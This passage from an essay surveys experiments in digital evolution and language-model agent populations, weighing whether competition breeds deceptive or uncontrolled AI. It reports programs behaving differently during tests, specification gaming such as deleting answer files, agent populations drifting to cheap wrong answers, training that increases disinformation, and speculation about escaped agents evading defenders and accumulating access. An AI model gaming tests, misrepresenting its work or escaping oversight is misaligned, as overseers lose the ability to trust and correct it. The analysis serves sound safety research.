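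Both worlds were fairly small by later standards, and JaxLife held at most 256 agents. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) reached populations of more than 60,000 on a grid of about a million cells in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*. Each agent has a network of roughly 10,000 to 25,000 parameters and no memory. It needs water, energy and biomass, the material from which agents make offspring. An agent that has collected enough can reproduce alone. Its child appears in the cell behind it, with a copy of its network in which every connection has changed slightly at random.

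In one set of runs, the agents couldn't attack and lived beside a beach. On a 256-by-256 grid, those in the water multiplied quickly at first, but some wandered inland, couldn't find their way back and died there, leaving their biomass on dry land. After 50,000 steps, the land held nearly twice as much uneaten biomass as before, and the water no longer held enough for a large population. The last agent died at about step 185,000, although none had cheated or attacked another.

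Agents with a compass did much better. Around step 150,000, some began travelling inland to eat the stranded biomass and then returning to the water. By step 200,000 they had cleared the beach, and the population survived to the end of the two-million-step run. On the three largest grids, this "mining" evolved in all 12 runs with a compass but in only one of the 12 runs without one.

Mining, a form of large-scale resource-gathering, spread because agents that mined had more offspring. But the miners took resources that no other agent could use, and returned some of them to circulation. Their spread is therefore evidence that selection favours acquiring resources, but not that it favours taking them from others.

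### How often agents attack

Bejjani and colleagues also ran worlds covered in water where agents could attack. A single attack kills every agent in the three-by-three square in front of the attacker. The victims' resources stay where they died, and the attacker can eat them. Some populations could see the cells around them and others were blind. On a grid of 512 by 512 cells, the averages over four runs of each kind were:

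| | Agents with vision | Blind agents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps spent eating | 53% | 40% |
| Share of steps spent moving | 26% | 42% |
| Share of steps spent attacking | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Agents killed per attack | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Average population | 16,345 | 7,323 |

An agent choosing at random among its nine possible actions would attack 11% of the time. Selection made attacks much rarer than that, and agents with vision spent about 35 times as many steps eating as attacking.

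Although attacks were a small share of what agents did, they were a serious danger to any one agent. If each agent attacks in 1.5% of steps and each attack kills 0.75 agents on average, attacks kill about 1.1% of the population at every step. If all agents faced the same risk, each would have only about a one in three chance of going 100 steps without being killed in an attack.

Vision seems to have made attacks more accurate, since agents with vision attacked less often and killed more per attack. But the number killed per attack also depends on how crowded the agents are. Blind agents sometimes gathered in dense clusters, where even a badly aimed attack could kill several others. In some of the smaller worlds, blind agents killed about one agent per attack.

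The researchers then changed the damage an attack does. In the original version, one attack was always fatal. Halving the damage, on a grid of 256 by 256 cells, considerably reduced both the number of attacks and the number of agents killed per attack. The population grew, and agents spent more time moving and eating. Cutting the damage to a quarter of the original made little further difference.

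There were only four runs for each level of damage, but nothing else about the world changed, so this is the clearest evidence from any of these worlds that the rules set the level of aggression. The explanation is that when killing a rival takes two attacks instead of one, the attacker spends twice as many steps on it and the victim has time to move away.

It is less clear why attacking helped agents at all. An attacker might benefit from eating what its victim leaves, or from having one fewer competitor nearby. Yaeger separated the benefit of food from any others by removing the food that dead agents left, with a surprising result. Bejjani and colleagues call the behaviour predation, but the variations they describe don't include that test.

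### Limits on hoarding and territory

The designers of these worlds capped how much an agent can hoard. In the world of Bejjani and colleagues, every agent can hold the same maximum amount of each resource. In Polyworld, a larger agent can store more energy, but it also uses more when it moves or turns.

Polyworld includes one way for an advantage to build on itself. The more energy an attacker has, the more damage it does, so a well-fed agent can kill more easily and then eat its victim. If that gain outweighed the extra energy a large body uses, big aggressive agents might take over. Yaeger set both the gain and the energy use, and he describes no such takeover.

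Territory was mostly just where agents happened to gather. The edge runners and the cannibals each occupied a particular part of their world, but Yaeger doesn't describe them driving others out. Turchin and Burtsev's bourgeois agents came closer to territorial behaviour, since their strategy was to defend a place against intruders.

An AI agent that obtained administrator passwords could use them to access more computers, and use those computers to reach others. Agents in these simulated worlds can't build up control in this way. They can kill a neighbour and eat what is left, but they can't permanently raise the limit on what they can hold or stop distant rivals from reproducing. Researchers could test whether selection favours accumulating control by letting agents use one resource to seize the next, and comparing runs with and without a cap on how much any agent can hold.

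## Whether selection rewards speed or sophistication

An agent that used each computer it controlled to reach the next would need memory, some ability to plan, and a way to predict what its rivals and overseers would do. These abilities take up program space and processor time that a rival without them can use to copy itself. Selection keeps such an ability only if it leads to enough extra copies to make up for the space and time it uses.

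The patient deceivers that Hendrycks worries about would need several such abilities at once. If competition makes agents simpler rather than more complex, these deceivers should be rare, although simple agents could still do harm.

### Shorter genomes, faster copies

The classic example of stripping down predates artificial life and used real molecules. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule* (1967), Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman copied the RNA of the virus Qβ in test tubes. In nature, this RNA has to carry instructions for the virus's protein coat and for parts of the enzyme that copies it. The researchers supplied the enzyme, so a molecule in the test tube needed only the parts that let the enzyme recognise and copy it.

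The researchers let copying run for 20 minutes, moved a small sample into a fresh tube of enzyme and raw materials, and repeated this 74 times. During these transfers they cut the copying time to five minutes, which favoured the molecules that the enzyme finished first. After the fourth transfer the RNA could no longer produce infectious virus. By the 74th it had lost 83% of its length, and its numbers grew 15 times as fast as those of the original. Its shorter length accounts for a factor of about six of this increase. The rest arose because the enzyme produced the short RNA about 2.6 times as fast by weight, perhaps because it interacted more efficiently with the shorter molecule.

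The molecules' fitness was implicit because nobody scored them. But the researchers deliberately selected for speed by shortening the intervals, and they supplied what the lost genes had helped to make.

Tierra's programs shrank in a similar way when every program got equal turns on the processor. In repeated runs, the descendants of Ray's 80-instruction ancestor stopped shrinking at different lengths, the shortest being 22 instructions. The time a program needs to produce an offspring is:

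cycles per offspring = length × cycles per instruction copied + other steps

| | Length | Cycles per instruction copied | Other steps | Cycles per offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | 10 | 39 | 839 |
| Shortest descendant | 22 | 6 | 14 | 146 |

With equal turns, the short program produces 5.75 offspring in the time the ancestor takes to produce one. Most of this advantage comes from having less to copy, and the rest from copying each instruction more quickly.

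Ray also grew pairs of programs together without mutation, and selection quickly removed very wasteful programs but not slightly wasteful ones. A 79-instruction program coexisted with programs of 80 and 81 instructions, but it drove a 93-instruction program to extinction after the system had executed about six million instructions. An 89-instruction program that executed about 40% more instructions than normal to copy itself died out before the system had executed one million.

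Short programs could still be ingenious. After copying each instruction, the ancestor's loop checks whether it has finished. At the end of a run of 15 billion instructions, Ray found a 36-instruction program that copied three instructions between checks, a technique programmers call unrolling the loop. It took 18 cycles to copy three instructions, or six per instruction.

Three of those 18 cycles went to a separate adaptation that doubled the program's share of processor time. This raised the number of cycles needed per instruction from five to six, but the program got them twice as fast, so six took only as long as three would have without the adaptation. Taking a larger share of a resource therefore more than made up for the extra cycles it required, in a program less than half as long as the ancestor.

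### When extra length costs nothing

Fortuna and colleagues write that rapid copying was the only selective pressure in Tierra and that it led to ever shorter genomes. That describes the runs in which programs got equal turns. If turns were proportional to length, the 22-instruction program would get only 22 cycles for every 80 the ancestor got. Its advantage in copying speed would fall from 5.75 times to about 1.6 times, and the remaining advantage would come entirely from copying more efficiently.

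In these runs, programs of 80 to 90 instructions, rather than a few dozen, dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Programs of about 400 to 800 instructions then replaced them within another one or two million executed instructions, and Ray never saw these communities return to shorter programs. When he gave long programs more than a proportional share of processor time, one run produced genomes of over 23,000 instructions.

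Fitness was implicit in all of these runs, so implicit fitness doesn't always favour short programs. The result depended on how Ray shared out processor time. But a long program isn't necessarily sophisticated, and Ray doesn't explain what the extra code did. Some of the benefit may have come from spreading the fixed steps outside the copying loop over more instructions. A 400-instruction program with the ancestor's copying loop and the same 39 other steps would copy itself about 4% faster per instruction than the ancestor.

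### Paying for complexity in Avida

To study when selection produces complex abilities, researchers need a measure of complexity that isn't just program length. In Avida, they can use the minimum number of NAND operations each logic function requires, which is known. The hardest function on Avida's usual list is EQU ("equals"), which compares two binary numbers and gives a 1 wherever their digits match. It takes at least five NANDs, and the shortest program researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

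In 2003, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, started 50 populations with an ancestor that could copy itself but perform no logic functions. They rewarded nine functions by multiplying an organism's processing speed:

| Functions | Minimum NANDs | Speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR_N | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND_N | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
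| EQU | 5 | 32 |

Each reward counted once in an organism's life, and the rewards multiplied together. An organism that performed all nine functions would run more than 33 million times as fast as an equally long one that performed none. Even if the code for EQU doubled the number of cycles an organism needed to reproduce, the reward for EQU would let it reproduce 16 times as fast as before. Lenski and colleagues also gave processor time in proportion to genome length, so extra code did not automatically slow reproduction.

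EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. In another 50 populations, the researchers rewarded EQU but none of the simpler functions, and it never evolved, even though these populations tried more genomes. They tended to have smaller genomes and shorter generations, and they tried an average of 21.5 million different genomes, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned rewards.

They failed because nothing preserved the parts from which EQU could evolve. In one population the researchers traced in detail, the first organism to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions. A single mutation completed EQU, but it depended on more than two dozen earlier ones. No particular simpler function was essential, though. When the researchers withdrew the rewards for one or two simpler functions at a time, EQU still evolved in 34%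 of populations.

The path to EQU also included some harmful mutations. In the population traced, the mutation just before EQU appeared cut the organism's fitness by more than half, and only two organisms ever carried that genome. Reversing this mutation in the first organism that performed EQU removed the function. So a lineage can survive a harmful mutation if the benefit follows quickly enough, but this depends on luck.

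In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that completed EQU also destroyed at least one simpler function, and in 13 it made copying less efficient. Without the reward for EQU, 20 of the 23 mutations would have been harmful. The researchers therefore encouraged complexity by rewarding both the finished function and useful functions along the way. As Lenski told O'Neill, complex features evolve if the environment favours some of the intermediate forms, even if those forms are useful for something else.

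### Parasites that make complexity pay

Other organisms can also make complexity advantageous. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) removed Avida's larger rewards for harder functions. An organism had to perform at least one of the nine functions to obtain resources, but EQU brought no more than NOT. The researchers ran 50 populations with parasites and 50 without. As usual in Avida, parasites could infect only hosts that shared a function with them, and each took 80% of its host's processor time.

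EQU evolved in 17 of the populations with parasites and in none of those without. An infected host keeps a fifth of its processor time, so a host that escapes infection has five times as much. Even if a harder function doubled the cycles that host needed to reproduce, it would still reproduce two and a half times as fast as an infected one.

Hosts had to keep moving to harder functions because the parasites evolved to perform four or five functions each, including ones that few current hosts used. Most host populations began by moving from NOT to NAND, which is equally easy. If parasites had performed only the function most common among current hosts, hosts could have switched back to NOT once the parasites caught up. But a host usually couldn't escape by returning to an old function, so it had to evolve a new one, and most of the new ones were harder. Zaman and colleagues describe the parasite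 population as having a "memory" of earlier hosts.

They tested this explanation by changing the parasites:

- When they picked out one resistant host and one new parasite at a time, so that no varied population of parasites could build up, hosts became no more complex than hosts without parasites.
- When they fixed the mix of parasites halfway through a run and exposed a new host population to it, the hosts became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less so than hosts whose parasites evolved with them.
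- When they replayed the changes in the parasites from an earlier run, regardless of what the new hosts did, the result was again in between.
- When they removed all parasites halfway through a run, hosts ended up much less complex than those whose parasites remained.

In a separate set of runs, every host started out able to perform EQU. Hosts without parasites lost this sophisticated ability. Average complexity fell both with and without parasites, but it settled at a higher level with them.

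Complexity still rose a little in the populations that started with NOT and had no parasites. They began with the simplest function that could gain them resources, so any change in complexity had to be an increase. Some increase is therefore likely even if selection doesn't favour complexity, so an increase alone doesn't prove that it does. In Polyworld, too, randomly drifting populations eventually overtook the selected ones in neural complexity.

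Parasites also favoured a narrow kind of sophistication, the ability to switch functions quickly over generations. Most hosts performed only one function at a time, because each additional function exposed them to more parasites. But mutations that replaced one function with another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites.

### Copying and problem-solving in the same program

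Avida's organisms start with working code for copying themselves. In Cicala and colleagues' July 2026 experiment, random Z80 programs had to evolve their copying code, and that code shared 32 bytes with any code for solving polynomials.

The early replicators that crowded out the problem-solvers used a long chain of instructions, with each pair copying two bytes. The shorter replicators that replaced them used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. The shorter ones also survived mutations better, so they took over even when the researchers removed the tasks, though they took over much faster with the tasks in place.

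The researchers then disabled LDIR and two related instructions. The best remaining method copied one byte at a time and needed its own loop, which made it harder to evolve. When programs were rewarded for completing tasks, those that used this method consistently took over. Without tasks, they had not fully replaced the early replicators after ten million rounds. Rewarding useful work favoured this more elaborate method because it took up less space.

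Cicala and colleagues also made computation expensive. The probability that a program which had solved its task would interact with another, and so have a chance to copy itself, was

p = 1 − Ck/512

where k is the average number of steps it used in the test, up to 512, and C sets the price of a step. A program that failed had a probability of 0.3. At the usual price of C = 0.3, even a solver that used all 512 steps had a probability of 0.7, so solving the task still paid. At C = 0.7, such a slow solver did no better than a program that failed, whereas one that used 50 steps still had a probability of about 0.93.

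When computation was penalised more heavily, programs evolved to stop as soon as they had the answer. In a minority of runs, some evolved to stop early during the test but keep running during interactions, when they could copy themselves. They did this using a processor register that usually held a nonzero number during the test but always held zero during interactions. A 32-byte program can therefore behave differently during a test, even though it doesn't understand what a test is.

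Here too, solutions to easy tasks helped programs solve harder ones. The researchers divided the population into 32 groups, each with a different polynomial to evaluate. When programs interacted only within their own group, they solved nothing harder than linear tasks. When 5% of pairings were with programs drawn from the whole population, solutions to easy tasks could spread to groups with harder ones, and some groups solved quadratic and cubic tasks. Giving the entire population a single task worked far less well. Partial credit for numerically close answers didn't help, perhaps because code that gives a nearly correct number isn't necessarily close to code that gives the correct one.

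Programs solved more of the hard tasks when the system copied them than when they had to carry their own copying code. When the system did the copying, programs solved each quadratic task in more than 96% of runs on average, compared with roughly 50–60% when they copied themselves. For cubic tasks, the figures were 21–31% and 4–7%. The system's copying was also free of errors, so the space saved by not carrying copying code may not explain the whole difference. But the comparison suggests that breeding is better suited than free self-copying to producing sophisticated programs, because breeders take over work that programs would otherwise have to do themselves.

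### What this means for strategic agents

Simple and complex organisms evolved under both kinds of fitness:

| Experiment | What determined fitness | Did extra ability bring more copies? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA in test tubes | Implicit | No, the researchers supplied what the lost genes had provided | 83% of length lost |
| Tierra with equal turns | Implicit | Only if it sped up copying or affected dealings with other programs | Genomes shrank from 80 instructions to as few as 22 |
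| Avida with a reward for EQU alone | Mostly the experimenters | Only once EQU was complete | EQU in none of 50 populations |
| Avida with nine rewards | Mostly the experimenters | Yes, at many stages | EQU in 23 of 50 |
| Avida with equal pay and no parasites | Partly the experimenters | No | EQU in none of 50 |
| Avida with equal pay and parasites | Partly the experimenters | Yes, by escaping infection | EQU in 17 of 50 |

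Selection favours simpler programs when unused code slows copying, or when something else supplies what the code used to provide. More complex programs do better when their complexity brings more copies and its parts are useful before the whole is finished. A large reward for only the finished ability wasn't enough to produce the logic function EQU.

Competition alone doesn't produce strategic agents. It can favour selfishness and simplicity together, as it did in Tierra, where parasites became shorter by running their neighbours' code. AI systems that spread without human control might likewise be crude programs that copy themselves quickly and with few resources. They could still overload computers or crowd out useful software, but they would be poor at deceiving people over long periods.

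Hendrycks's scenario is different because companies would pay for sophistication. A company has reasons to buy an agent that plans, remembers and predicts what people want, and each of these abilities is useful without the others. This is closer to Avida with nine rewards than to Avida with a reward for EQU alone. Companies also do the copying, so agents don't need to spend any capacity on replicating. And developers can add a large improvement deliberately instead of waiting for a lucky series of mutations, so missing intermediate steps are less of an obstacle.

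These experiments therefore support his claim that commercial competition can produce agents with the abilities a strategic deceiver would need, but not the further claim that such agents would use those abilities against people. Avida's organisms evolved to perform logic functions because the researchers rewarded them for it, and the same abilities could serve an honest agent equally well.

For agents that escaped human control, whether selection rewarded speed or sophistication would depend partly on their opponents. If nobody hunted them, abilities that didn't help them spread would be a burden, as EQU was for hosts without parasites. Defenders who blocked each trick as they discovered it would resemble the parasites that drove hosts towards EQU. They might delete most of the escaped agents, but the survivors would tend to be those with tricks the defenders had not seen.

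## Whether people who control copying get the traits they want

Defenders who hunt escaped agents can block only the tricks they have discovered. Breeders have a similar problem with agents that never escape, because they must decide which to keep based only on what they have seen them do. Boudry and Friederich expect people to breed docile AI systems much as they bred docile dogs. Whether this works depends on how closely the behaviour breeders see and reward matches the behaviour they want.

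### Organisms that passed the test

Charles Ofria tried to stop his Avida organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. He was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates, and wanted to separate this from the advantage they gain by doing tasks for extra processor time. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment. It deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent.

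Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that he had been giving the organisms the same input numbers in every test. They had evolved not to copy themselves when they received those numbers, so they passed the tests and then copied themselves quickly in the main population.

He next drew the test inputs from the same random distribution that the organisms met outside the test. This helped, but copying rates still rose. Some organisms did the rewarded tasks only part of the time, at random. One that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. And because the system tested only new mutants, an organism that passed once could leave exact copies that were never tested.

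Repeating the test would have caught most of these organisms, because one that does a task half the time has only about a one in 1,000 chance of not doing it in any of ten tests. It would not have caught the earlier organisms, which responded to the test inputs themselves and so would have passed all ten. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and deleting, as the experiment ran, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

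Ofria's own screening favoured fast copiers that hid their speed, because it deleted only those that showed it, though none of these organisms had an aim to hide. Breeders can therefore select for misleading behaviour without wanting it, as Cicala and colleagues did with the Z80 programs that stopped early only during a test.

### Rewards met without the task

Ofria was trying to keep a trait out, but breeders more often try to produce one by rewarding something they can measure. This worked for the logic function EQU because Avida could check directly whether an organism's output was correct, but many desirable traits are harder to check.

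Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and at first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that scored well without moving. He then scored creatures by the greatest height reached by the block that started lowest. Some now scored nearly ten times better, again without jumping. They had evolved a long pole with a heavy head on top. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

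GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty computer programs, scores each candidate by how many tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers, and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In another experiment, programs scored points for matching correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring software then gave every program full marks.

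Breeders also get the traits they want. Peter Bentley evolved table designs by rewarding features such as a flat top, stability under a load and low weight. Several designs worked, and a table built from one of them stayed in use for nearly two decades.

We can't tell from these stories how often each outcome occurs. The collection's organisers asked for anecdotes on mailing lists and chose 32 from 90 submissions. They think the gap between what researchers mean to select and what they do select is probably the most common source of surprise in the field, but they leave a survey to future work. Nobody counted the experiments that went as planned. Many failures are also missing, because researchers usually fix such problems without publishing them and can't report exploits they didn't notice.

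The anecdotes show that people who control copying don't always get the trait they want. To learn how a reward changes a population, we need repeated runs and a comparison run without selection.

### A market of language-model agents

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (October 2026), Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues ran populations of 20 agents through 25 rounds of arithmetic. The agents all used the same language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. In each round, all 20 tried the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

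Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer it submitted, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, they paid no fines but paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote.

Agents left the population when their balance fell below zero. To replace each one, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a variation of that agent's prompt for the newcomer. In a neutral condition with no payments, two random agents left each round and the new prompts came from random parents. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

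An agent could break even in the first market if it was right 80% of the time, and in the second if it used 100 tokens per answer. The first agents fell far short of both standards, losing a little over 200 units per round on average in either market. The populations then changed as follows:

| | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 | Tokens per answer in round 1 | Tokens per answer in round 25 |
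|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens charged for | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Each market produced more of what it rewarded. But in the market that charged for tokens, nine out of ten answers were wrong by the end. Selection there was so strong that in eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder.

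The rise in accuracy in the neutral condition was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for 12 comparisons. But with only ten runs, they could easily have missed a real trend. Claude may have tended to add instructions to work carefully when it rewrote prompts, regardless of which agents survived. That would be a bias in inheritance, the second term of the Price equation.

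In the market with fines, accuracy rose from 37% to significantly above the neutral level of 67%, so selection contributed to the rise but may not account for all of it. Token use also rose there, but it did not end significantly above its neutral level, so the increase could have come from the rewriting. In the other market, accuracy and token use both ended significantly below their neutral levels, so selection outweighed any tendency towards longer and better answers.

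### Correlated traits

Accuracy fell in the second market, although nobody penalised it, because accuracy and token use are correlated traits, which change together under selection because they have a shared basis. Claude multiplies large numbers more reliably when it writes out the steps, which takes tokens. Across 1,751 agents, the correlation between average accuracy and average token use was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was 0.78 in the neutral condition, so selection had not created it.

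The evolved prompts show how this happened. Late prompts in the market with fines instructed agents to work step by step and check their calculations. In the market that charged for tokens, one prompt read, "Do not write a single word."

No agent needed a selfish aim for this to happen. Pilgrim and colleagues told neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts how the market paid. They also gave the agents no feedback and no memory of earlier rounds, so the agents had no opportunity to work out that bad answers would earn fees. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the outcome to the selfish behaviour that Hendrycks describes, since the agents collected fees for useless answers. Terse prompts were selfish in the evolutionary sense, because they spread and displaced prompts that produced better answers.

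The experiment lends some support to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's warning that breeding AI for ability may erode human control, but it doesn't show whether more capable agents are harder to control. Researchers would have to measure that correlation, preferably in agents not yet selected for ability.

Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge that their market was unrealistic. The agents didn't communicate, trade or set prices, and they tested only one model on one kind of task. They also used a pilot study to adjust the rewriting instructions, the population size and the number of rounds. They present the experiment as an example of how such evolution can happen, not as a typical case. People still set the rules and controlled copying, so this was a breeder scenario even though nobody scored the agents directly.

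The researchers suggest trying a market that prices both traits. Their averages allow a rough guess at the result. With both charges in force, a typical late agent from the market with fines would pay 443 units for tokens and an average of 30 in fines per round. One from the other market would pay 160 for tokens and 450 in fines. Both would lose money, but the more accurate agent, from the market with fines, would lose less.

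If customers checked only some answers, however, the terse agent would pay fewer fines, and at these prices it would do better than the accurate one whenever they checked fewer than about two thirds. An agent with an intermediate prompt might beat both, but the calculation shows that protecting quality can take a lot of checking when careful work is expensive. Pilgrim and colleagues also expect poor agents to do badly where people verify the work, but note that in some fields people can't or don't.

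### Training for an audience's approval

Companies also change AI systems by training them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to appeal to an audience. The models wrote product sales pitches, political campaign statements and social-media posts about news. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who each chose between two messages.

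El and Zou trained each model to produce messages like those most of the audience preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments on the messages.

In the simulated market, the language model stayed the same, and the population changed because some prompts left more copies than others. El and Zou instead altered the parameters of a single model. Their audience selected messages, but the messages didn't reproduce, and no version of the model multiplied at another's expense, so this was not selection among a population of agents. The experiment is evidence about how a model changes from one version to the next. Hendrycks's prediction depends partly on whether such changes remove undesirable traits or add to them.

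Although the models had instructions to stay truthful, training made undesirable content more common in nine of ten comparisons, which covered five kinds of content from each of the two models. The largest proportional increase was in disinformation in Qwen's social-media posts, which rose by 189% with text feedback, from about 17 posts in 1,024 (1.7%) to 49 (4.8%). The exception was Llama's social-media posts, where disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5% with the same method, even though the audience liked the posts more.

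An increase in misleading messages didn't always come with more success. Without text feedback, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose by 57%, but only from about 9 in 1,024 to 15, and the audience barely preferred the new pitches.

The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by facts such as age, education and income rather than by biographies. Populist rhetoric and misrepresentation still rose, by an average of 19% and 18% respectively. But disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell by about 6%.

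El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. They only said which description made them more likely to buy. In one example, Qwen or Llama invented the detail that a watch case it was advertising was made of silicone. A customer who received a case made of something else might return it or leave a bad review. El and Zou accept that feedback from real users could discourage fabrication.

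### Whether developers notice and correct bad traits

Boudry claims that developers select against deception, and cites a post by the technology-policy analyst Will Rinehart in support. Rinehart argues that competition pushes companies towards better alignment, because the pressure to release new models also gives them reasons to build better alignment tools. Models have scored better on alignment tests over time.

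We would expect rising scores if Boudry is right. But Ofria's organisms passed their test too, and he discovered the problem only because he was also measuring copying rates in the main population. Better test scores are therefore much stronger evidence when bad behaviour becomes rarer in ordinary use as well.

The experiments with digital evolution give Boudry some support, since researchers who noticed an exploit could often correct it. GenProg eventually produced working repairs after its users changed the scoring or banned certain behaviour. Correction could take several attempts, though, and didn't always succeed. A group of physicists used evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the first results put every atom at the same point in space. They corrected their model, got results that broke another physical law, and ended the collaboration.

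Some bad traits are easier for a developer to notice than others. Anyone who read the prompts in the simulated market would have seen agents told not to show their working. The rise in misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches, from 0.9% to 1.4%, would be much harder to see. By a standard statistical calculation, a developer would need to check roughly 6,700 pitches from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

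Software can do that much checking cheaply. El and Zou, for example, used the language model GPT-4o to look for undesirable content. They suggest running such checks during training, but warn that no set of checks will cover every kind of bad behaviour.

Someone other than the company that built a model may also change it. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on election content, OpenAI's system rejected the job, which is the kind of control Boudry expects. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media. Anyone can download open models such as Qwen and Llama and retrain them without such a check.

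A seller who retrains a model has less reason than its original developer to check it for misleading sales pitches, because the seller gets the extra sales while customers suffer most of the harm. Boudry accepts that people can breed harmful systems for profit, but this seller can produce a deceptive model without wanting to or knowing it.

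## Whether the results carry over to language-model agents

The arithmetic market had both inheritance and selection, because new agents received altered copies of the prompts that had earned the most. Some other experiments with language-model agents are also described as "evolution" but lack inheritance, selection or both. Agents that change in such an experiment may have learned something or followed habits from their training, so the change is little evidence of which agents competition would favour.

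### Strategies passed on as advice

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 copies of one language model play a giving game. Each agent started with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, the agents met in pairs, and one agent in each pair could give units to the other, which received twice as many. No two agents met twice, so none could return a favour directly. But the giver saw what share of its units the recipient had last given away, and could trace the same information back through up to two earlier partners.

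After each game, the six richest agents survived and the researchers discarded the rest. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own modified strategies. Each run lasted ten generations, and the researchers did five runs for each of three models.

Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative in three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away between 50% and 54% of its units on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Gemini 1.5 Flash populations sometimes improved and then collapsed. GPT-4o populations became slightly poorer over the generations in all five runs.

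Cooperation can survive here because agents have reputations. If agents help only those with a good reputation, free riders can't spread as long as

qb > c

where q is the chance of knowing the recipient's reputation. Gifts doubled in value, so b was twice c, and givers needed to know more than half the time. When the researchers let givers see only the recipient's last gift and nothing further back, cooperation rose less among Claude agents.

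Inheritance and selection were both present, but they may not explain the result. Suppose 12 agents give 50% on average, the six survivors give 52%, and the six newcomers write strategies that give 58%. The next generation gives 55%. Selection accounts for 2 points of the rise, because it removed the stingier agents, and the strategies the newcomers wrote account for the other 3.

Vallinder and Hughes saw signs of such a bias. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Selection favoured the more generous agents in six generations of the best Claude run and two of the best GPT-4o run. The researchers ran no comparison without selection, such as the neutral condition Pilgrim and colleagues later included, so they couldn't measure how much the bias and selection each contributed. The agents also knew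 that only the best half would survive, so they could plan for it.

### Newer models

Companies have since replaced all three models. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested four newer ones using a method that Richard Willis and others introduced in 2025. Each model wrote 25 cooperative, 25 aggressive and 25 neutral strategies for a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma, then turned them into programs.

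A simulation then put 12 agents in competition, starting with four for each of the three attitudes. It used the Moran process, in which agents with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce and each new copy replaces a random agent. Cooperation won most often in ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt style. Aggression won between 2% and 27% of runs, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

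Aggressive strategies did badly because the cooperative ones stopped cooperating with opponents that cheated them. For example, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned about 1.1 points a round against its cooperative strategies, while two cooperative strategies playing each other earned 3 each.

However, the results depended heavily on the starting conditions. When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and each move had a 10% chance of coming out wrong, aggression won between 52% and 77% of runs. Chance alone would have given 67%, so selection no longer clearly favoured either side.

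The simulated agents underwent real selection and passed on their attitudes exactly. But nothing mutated, so no new kind of cheat could appear. The experiment shows which of three predefined attitudes wins, and the winner depends partly on who wrote the strategies. *Not a Monolith* (2026), which applies the same approach to Chinese models, also reports differences between laboratories.

Which agents do well also depends on the game. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) simulated competition among cooperative agents, deceptive agents and agents that simply maximised their own payoffs, all using the model Kimi-K2. Cooperative agents succeeded in the prisoner's dilemma, but the payoff-maximisers dominated a game that required reasoning about space and time.

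### Many users copying one another

An agent in these two-player games can punish a partner that cheats by refusing to cooperate with it, but agents in a large group often can't, because they don't know who cheated. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* by simulating 512 users, each with an AI assistant. Each user chose one of three models and told it either to be selfish or to serve the group.

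In every generation, each user compared results with one other user and sometimes copied that user's model and instruction. Users were more likely to copy someone who had earned more, but selection was weak, since even a user with the worst possible result copied one with the best possible result only 73% of the time. The simulation ran for 2,000 generations, with occasional random changes.

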